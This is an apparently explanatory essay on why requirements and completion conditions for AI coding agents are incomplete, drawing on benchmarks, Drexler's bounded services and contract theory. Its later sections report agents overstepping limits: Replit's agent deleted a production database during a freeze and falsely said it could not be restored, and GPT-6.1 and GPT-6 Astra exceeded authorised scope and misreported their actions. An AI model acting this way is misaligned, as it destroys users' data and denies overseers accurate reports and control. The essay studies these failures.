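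Models guessed requirements about format best (70.7%), such as starting with a summary. They did much worse on requirements that apply only in certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in one project. An agent translating an old system carried over the rules written explicitly in the source code, but missed a rule that stopped users from deleting certain codes, because the list of protected codes was loaded from a database when the program started.

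Models' correct guesses about unstated requirements were also unstable. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Across several updates, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Someone who needs one good answer can ignore this, but if a company runs the same prompt every day, the output may stop meeting a requirement the company never wrote down.

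Stating every requirement can also make a model less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model. Yang and colleagues got better results by testing which requirements a model already met without being told and leaving those out, which also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. The 41.1% rate of successful guessing also depends on which requirements the researchers chose, so it isn't a general rate.

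*TestJack* (2026) suggests that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because training rewards behaviour that tests check and many agents are told to keep their changes small.

### Whether agents ask

Coding agents recovered much of their success rate when Vijayvargiya and colleagues required them to ask questions. The study also tested whether agents could tell full bug reports from stripped ones when asking was optional. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the stripped reports. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on only 18% of them and asked unnecessary questions on 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on almost every report, including 93% of the full ones.

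The better agents also asked better questions. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the program should behave. When compelled to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a harder test with models from early 2026. They hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them in programming and half in querying databases. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Many gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work, so it couldn't ask all its questions at the beginning. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in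 three attempts:

| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, agent may ask | Programming, full information | Programming, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The falls are so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 35% of the gaps. An agent with a 35% chance of noticing each of four independent gaps would notice all four only about 1.5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and their simulated human replied "irrelevant question" to anything that didn't match a listed gap. A real colleague would usually be more helpful. The results are still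 poor, because agents that could do the work left most of the programming gaps unresolved. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, it learned to ask better ones and solved more tasks.

Models that interview users without a guide can also miss whole subjects. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), such models uncovered almost no requirements about visual style, while a system that followed a structured guide uncovered many.

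### Requirements that arrive over several messages

People often supply missing details later, as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use details that arrived this way. They split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

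In one of the original problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "3 hours" and then build on that answer. The researchers found that models often proposed full solutions too early and then relied on them too heavily.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the pieces in a single message scored 95% as well as on the original wording. A model's score in its better runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled.

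On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 out of 100 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when the instruction arrived in pieces. Restating all the pieces in a final message raised the average to 76.6. Someone who has worked out what they want during a long conversation may therefore get better results by writing it all down and starting a new conversation with it.

Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy dropped by 33%. On some Python tasks, certain models lost only 10 to 20%.

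Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations more like real ones by having simulated users add a missing detail twice, correct an earlier detail twice and switch to a related task twice in each conversation. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2 points. The coding results come from 50 tasks, so 6 points is three tasks. Three other models scored zero on the coding conversations. At least one of them, GPT-5.1, had reached its command limit, so its zero doesn't measure how well it followed the user.

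*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that mostly avoided these failures, keeping nearly all of its single-message performance. But a program can get worse even when the conversation goes well. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), between 40 and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier as requirements accumulated over eight messages. Later messages rarely restored it. This is a reason to rerun the old tests after each new requirement.

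### Criteria that change during grading

A requester may be unable to answer an agent's question until they have seen a result. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this among people building automatic checks for language model output. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them decide on the criteria. They call this *criteria drift*, and report that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had read.

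Suppose the owner of the invoicing service asks for "polite" reminders and starts reading a batch of 50 drafts. After accepting the first ten, she notices that several apologise for asking, which makes payment sound optional, so she decides to reject any draft that apologises. If she doesn't recheck those ten, she will reject later drafts for a fault she accepted in earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues found some of their 60 requirements by running prompts on smaller models and having another model check the outputs for mistakes that suggested a missing requirement. A requester can do the same with a small sample before writing the completion condition for a large job. The requester might adjust the criteria to fit whatever the agent happened to produce, so it helps to settle them after the sample and then grade everything, including the sample, by the final version.

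### Writing the specification first

Several companies now offer tools that make an agent write a specification before any code. Kiro, a code editor from Amazon, turns a request into three files containing the requirements, the design and a list of tasks. The user can correct each file before the agent continues. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free set of templates and commands for various agents, follows a similar sequence and has a marker for points that need clarification. Amazon and GitHub both say this reduces guesswork, but they are describing their own products.

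Kiro writes its acceptance criteria in the *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax* (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009. They had tried it by rewriting airworthiness rules for engine control systems. EARS consists of a few sentence patterns, most of which start with a fixed keyword. The request for reminders might become:

| When the pattern applies | Requirement |
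|---|---|
| Always | The service shall state the invoice number and the amount owed in every reminder. |
| After an event | When an invoice becomes seven days overdue, the service shall email one reminder to the customer. |
| During a state | While a customer disputes an invoice, the service shall send no reminder about it. |
| Only with an optional feature | Where an account accepts online payment, the service shall include a payment link. |
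| After something goes wrong | If an email address rejects a reminder, then the service shall notify the account's owner. |

Someone had to invent or ask for every detail in this table. The patterns can help by prompting questions. For instance, an author who reaches "While" has to consider whether any state should change the behaviour. But the patterns don't guarantee that the sentences work together. If a dispute lasts from day five to day ten, the invoice becomes seven days overdue while reminders are off, and the table doesn't specify whether the customer ever gets a reminder.

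There is little independent evidence about these tools. Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried them in 2025. For a small bug, Kiro wrote four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. An agent using Spec Kit mistook a description of existing code for a request and wrote the code again. One person's trial can't show how the tools perform in general, but it illustrates that after a long specification is written, both the person and the agent have to read it.

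Many projects also keep standing instructions for agents in a file, often called AGENTS.md. Much like a definition of done, it might list the commands that run the tests, the project's style rules and the files an agent must not touch. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested such files in 2026 and found that they tended to lower agents' success rates and raise running costs by more than 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, and some unnecessary ones made the task harder. The researchers recommend including only minimal requirements, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings on long prompts. A file that makes the agent do more tests or follow a house style could still be worth the cost to a team that values these things.

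Even with a complete specification, an agent has to notice its own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on sequences of 20 requests, each with a full specification that three families of models had checked against hidden tests. The setup resembles working through the task list in a specification-first tool when nobody checks the work between tasks. On average, the agents finished 51% of the sequences with all the tests passing. They declared a request done when their own tests passed, and the next request failed about twice as often if it built on an undetected mistake. Giving the agents a single message after each failure that verification had failed, and one chance to repair the work, raised the average to 59%.

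### Whole commissioned projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files. People compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the paper was published in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Agents are much stronger now, so that score is mainly a historical baseline.

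Most of the reported failures concerned ability. Evaluators complained most often of poor quality, then of incomplete work, and some files were corrupt or empty. In one kind of failure, the agent missed a stated requirement, such as by delivering an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. In another, a house looked different from one view to the next. A brief might not forbid that, but anyone commissioning pictures of a house would expect it to stay the same, and asking the client would hardly have helped.

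*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) separated the two causes more directly. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client without limit. It must then build the software without further contact, and passes if the result meets every acceptance test. Nine recent models scored between 39% and 67%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest.

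Two of the weaker models also did the tasks with no client and with the complete requirements:

| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and the project files | 6% | 5% |
| Also the answers to its own questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking made a large difference, but the agents had instructions to ask, which many requesters wouldn't think to include. After asking, GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 51 tasks. Complete requirements would have raised its score by 26 points, so roughly half of those failures seem to come from requirements it never obtained or didn't understand. The other 25 points mostly reflect a lack of ability. GLM-5.3 Flash's failures also split about evenly between these causes. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison for GPT-6 Astra, whose remaining failures could have a different mix of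 causes.

The agents didn't always understand the client's answers. When questioned afterwards, they gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For 6.1 to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the test for it.

The simulated client had an advantage over a real one because it knew all the requirements from the start. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came up later, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether the client had forgotten to mention them or thought of them only after seeing some of the work.

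## How far the software record applies to AI tasks

Clients who keep adding requirements make it hard to say when a task is over. Drexler (2019) nevertheless argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI could do almost all practical work as a collection of services, each performing tasks of limited scope and duration. If he is right, people could use highly capable AI without building a system that pursues an open-ended goal.

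### Why Drexler expects tasks to be bounded

Drexler's main example is machine translation. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making the system more intelligent does not enlarge that task. Some researchers fear that an AI system with long-term goals would gather resources and resist shutdown. Neither would help a system finish a short task, so Drexler expects that developers who train systems for low cost will suppress such behaviour.

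Drexler also points out that customers want a service without undue cost or delay, so the work comes with a budget and a deadline. The work around a service, such as asking users what they want, monitoring quality and upgrading the system, has the same limits. He describes ordinary development objectives as limited in purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Self-driving software, for instance, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

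He thinks none of this requires a formal specification. Developers of translation systems never formally defined translation, because training examples and measures of success conveyed it well enough. For harder cases, he suggests that AI systems could learn from news, fiction, law and other writing to predict what people would disapprove of, and could ask for advice when unsure.

Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he thinks the criteria for approval may be intractable when a task has broad effects on human affairs.

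A task can also be bounded without being well specified. For example, a translation system stops after each sentence even when its translation is wrong. The history of software therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI tasks can end. It is better evidence about whether people will want the result and whether they will remember to say which side effects they permit.

### The argument from precedent

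The pessimistic argument is that software requirements are chronically inadequate and similar people specify AI tasks in similar ways, so the completion conditions for AI tasks will be inadequate too.

The surveys and case histories support fairly well the claim that software requirements are chronically inadequate, if "inadequate" means that they usually omit something the requester cares about. They don't show that the work usually fails. People often work around a gap or repair it later. Django remained useful for almost two years after Jensen reported the wrong cutoff, and firms pay their staff with software packages that nobody specified for them.

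The claim about similar people and similar methods fits coding agents, since developers give them one-line requests, acceptance criteria and standing instructions, much as they did with human colleagues. But some requesters have less practice than a professional engineer. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Replit, which sells an agent that builds software from plain-language requests, promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills who used the agent to build a program for his company. Such a person may write a poor specification, but he knows the need first-hand and has no engineer in between to misunderstand it.

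Translation fits the claim less well. Developers define a translation service once, largely through examples, and then many people use it. Drexler expects wide use to help, since one user's correction can improve the service for everyone. A one-off request to a coding agent doesn't get that benefit.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if replacing a person with an AI system makes no difference. An AI system might need a better completion condition than a person would, or it might make a poor one easier to fix.

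### What changes when an AI system does the work

Tasks can be smaller with AI agents because nobody has to recruit an agent or negotiate its contract. A requester can hand over ten minutes of work, and a condition for ten minutes of work is easier to write in full. But a project split into small tasks needs all of their conditions to be right. If each of 20 tasks independently has a 95% chance of an adequate condition, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents completed just over half of the sequences of 20 requests, even with full specifications. The idea that smaller tasks lead to better results for the whole project is a conjecture.

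Retries are also cheap and getting cheaper. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* relays results for two OpenAI models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether maintainers would merge a change. The smaller model, Sol, scored within about half a point of Astra at roughly a fifth of the cost. But a second attempt helps only if somebody can tell that the first one failed. The agents that wrote research papers for Kirgis and colleagues had more than half their model budget left when they submitted papers that the experts rejected.

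An agent can also draft questions and tests. There is good evidence that questions help, since two models did far better on SWE-Clar when they could question the client. The evidence for tests is weaker. Webtekno says early users of GPT-6.2 Astra reported more focused tests and fewer rounds of revision, but these are selected impressions of a new product. An agent's tests can also repeat its misreading of the request.

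Other differences count against the precedent. Agents may lack local knowledge, such as the fact that the invoicing company's sales staff compete for commission. Yang and colleagues found that models rarely guessed requirements that apply only in certain conditions, but their experiment didn't separate local knowledge from general knowledge. An agent that can search a company's messages might have more local knowledge than a new employee. Any estimate of how much this difference matters is therefore also conjecture.

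At the company that set out to double its pull requests, agents produced work faster than people reviewed it. Human reviewers can object to things that no written condition mentions, so when they see less of the work, more depends on what the requester wrote down.

Agents can also act on the same gap many times. A programmer who misreads a rule usually builds one faulty feature. Copies of one model will often read the rule in the same way, so a company that gives 500 of them the same instructions could have 500 faulty changes before anyone inspects the first. For ordinary software work, this is conjecture. The nearest evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI said more than 1,000 agents were involved. The incident shows that many agents can cross a boundary together, but it began in a cybersecurity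 evaluation in which the agents were assigned to attack things.

### What human agreements leave unwritten

Economists and lawyers have long studied agreements that don't cover everything. A *complete contract* would specify what each party must do, and what they receive, in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete promise leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

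Contracts have gaps partly because people can't think of every circumstance, and writing down the ones they do think of takes time. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or trust a court to decide better later. A software team that postpones a decision until it has seen a prototype is acting much like the people who plan to renegotiate.

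Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to the reward function of an AI system, the formula that scores its behaviour. Their main example, borrowed from Amodei and colleagues, is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot trained in an empty room, but a vase stands in its path when it is put to use. The reward function has no term for the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

A worker whose contract pays her only to move boxes would still walk around a vase in her path. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Her contract also contains *implied terms*, which are obligations that law and custom add to the written words. These terms protect her too, for example by excusing her from finishing the job if her employer locks her out.

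Adding a rule about vases isn't enough to solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, most people would want the worker to break the vase to save time, though they might not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to predict what the community around them would condemn, and to count that against an action, instead of relying on a fixed list of built-in values.

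The specifications in the software record didn't have to state everything, because the programmers who read them also knew what their colleagues and customers would find outrageous. A worker without that knowledge could do worse with the same text, in which case the record would overstate how well specifications work for AI tasks.

Unlike the robot, current AI systems have the relevant knowledge. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what annoys people, and it would very probably avoid the vase if asked to plan a route for the boxes. It is less certain that a model will act on such knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it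 was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A human contractor who acted on that reasoning would risk being sued. An agent pays no damages and has no career to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such external penalties are hard to transfer to AI.

### Limits on what else may change

A completion condition usually describes something that must be true at the end, such as all tests passing. An agent can meet that condition while damaging something else, so the requester also has to say what the agent may change, which systems it may use, and when it needs permission.

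An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when an AI agent has no effective limit. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

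Lemkin had stated the limit, so a more complete specification would not have helped much. Replit had no means of enforcing it, and The Register quotes his complaint that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products. Fortune reports that Masad responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving data restoration, and starting work on a planning-only mode. With separate databases, an agent that ignores the instruction should have no live data to delete.

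The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback included database changes. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes the cause.

OpenAI had trouble with the same kind of limit more than a year later. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. The misreporting makes the overstepping worse, because a requester who relies on the model's report won't learn that it exceeded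 its authority.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. If the invoice export fails because the agent lacks a password, a persistent agent may look for one elsewhere, while a cautious agent stops and leaves the work unfinished. A clear statement of which obstacles the agent may remove would help it persist while staying within its scope.

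Tests of whether models stay within scope can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it could tell it was in a simulation. Even so, these results suggest that a model with a perfect score on one test of scope may not respect limits in another setting.

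Instead of listing every forbidden action, a requester could forbid everything the task doesn't mention. In some tests, AISI told Astra that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, but the model still sometimes attacked other simulated targets. The rule covered those targets, so the model failed to follow it. As at Replit, a technical barrier is safer than a written instruction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

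Barriers also block useful work. An agent without internet access can't look up a standard, and one without access to the live database can't repair it. Someone still has to decide which kinds of access the task needs.

### Three tasks compared

How far the software record applies depends on the task. Suppose the invoicing company wants an agent to port a library (a collection of reusable code) to another programming language, redesign its sign-up page, and keep its service secure. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements:

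| | Port a library | Redesign a sign-up page | Keep a service secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the need | High, if the new version should behave like the old one | Moderate, because the owner's taste and visitors' habits change | Low, because attackers and the service both change |
| Quality of the oracle | Good, because the old version supplies answers | Weak before release, better once visitors use the page | Poor, because tests can't show that no flaw remains |
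| Cost of a wrong acceptance | Usually moderate | Usually small | Potentially very high |
| Reversibility | Good while the old version is available | Good, apart from lost customers | Often poor, because nobody can recall leaked data |

The software record gives the most reason for confidence about the port. An agent can run both versions on a million inputs and examine every difference, and if the port fails, the company has lost little more than what it spent on the attempt. Bun's port still introduced 19 known regressions, so the company should keep the old version ready. It should also check what the new version writes to the database, because restoring the old code won't correct invoices that the new code has already saved with the wrong date.

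Retrying the sign-up page takes longer than it seems, because the owner has to test each version on visitors. Suppose 20% of visitors currently finish signing up and she hopes for 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level, she needs about 6,500 visitors for each version. With 500 visitors a day, one comparison takes 26 days, even if the agent can draft fifty pages in an hour. She can reject ugly pages immediately, but her taste only partly predicts what visitors will do.

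The instructions for the sign-up page also need to limit side effects. An agent could increase sign-ups by removing the step that confirms each email address, but many of the new accounts would have no real user. The owner might ask for more completed sign-ups, with every address still confirmed and no change to the information the page collects. She would probably think of another condition after seeing the first design.

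Keeping the service secure includes many bounded tasks, such as repairing a known flaw, but isn't itself bounded. Mistakenly accepting inadequate work is much harder to notice here than in the other two tasks. Users complain when a ported library crashes, and the owner can see sign-ups fall, but an intruder who copies the customer list may leave no visible sign. Once the company finds out, another attempt at the repair can prevent further thefts but can't undo the first.

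A task's circumstances can affect these ratings more than its type. If the library calculates doses for a hospital's infusion pumps, the agent can compare the old and new versions just as easily, but wrongly accepting the new version could kill a patient before anyone switches back.
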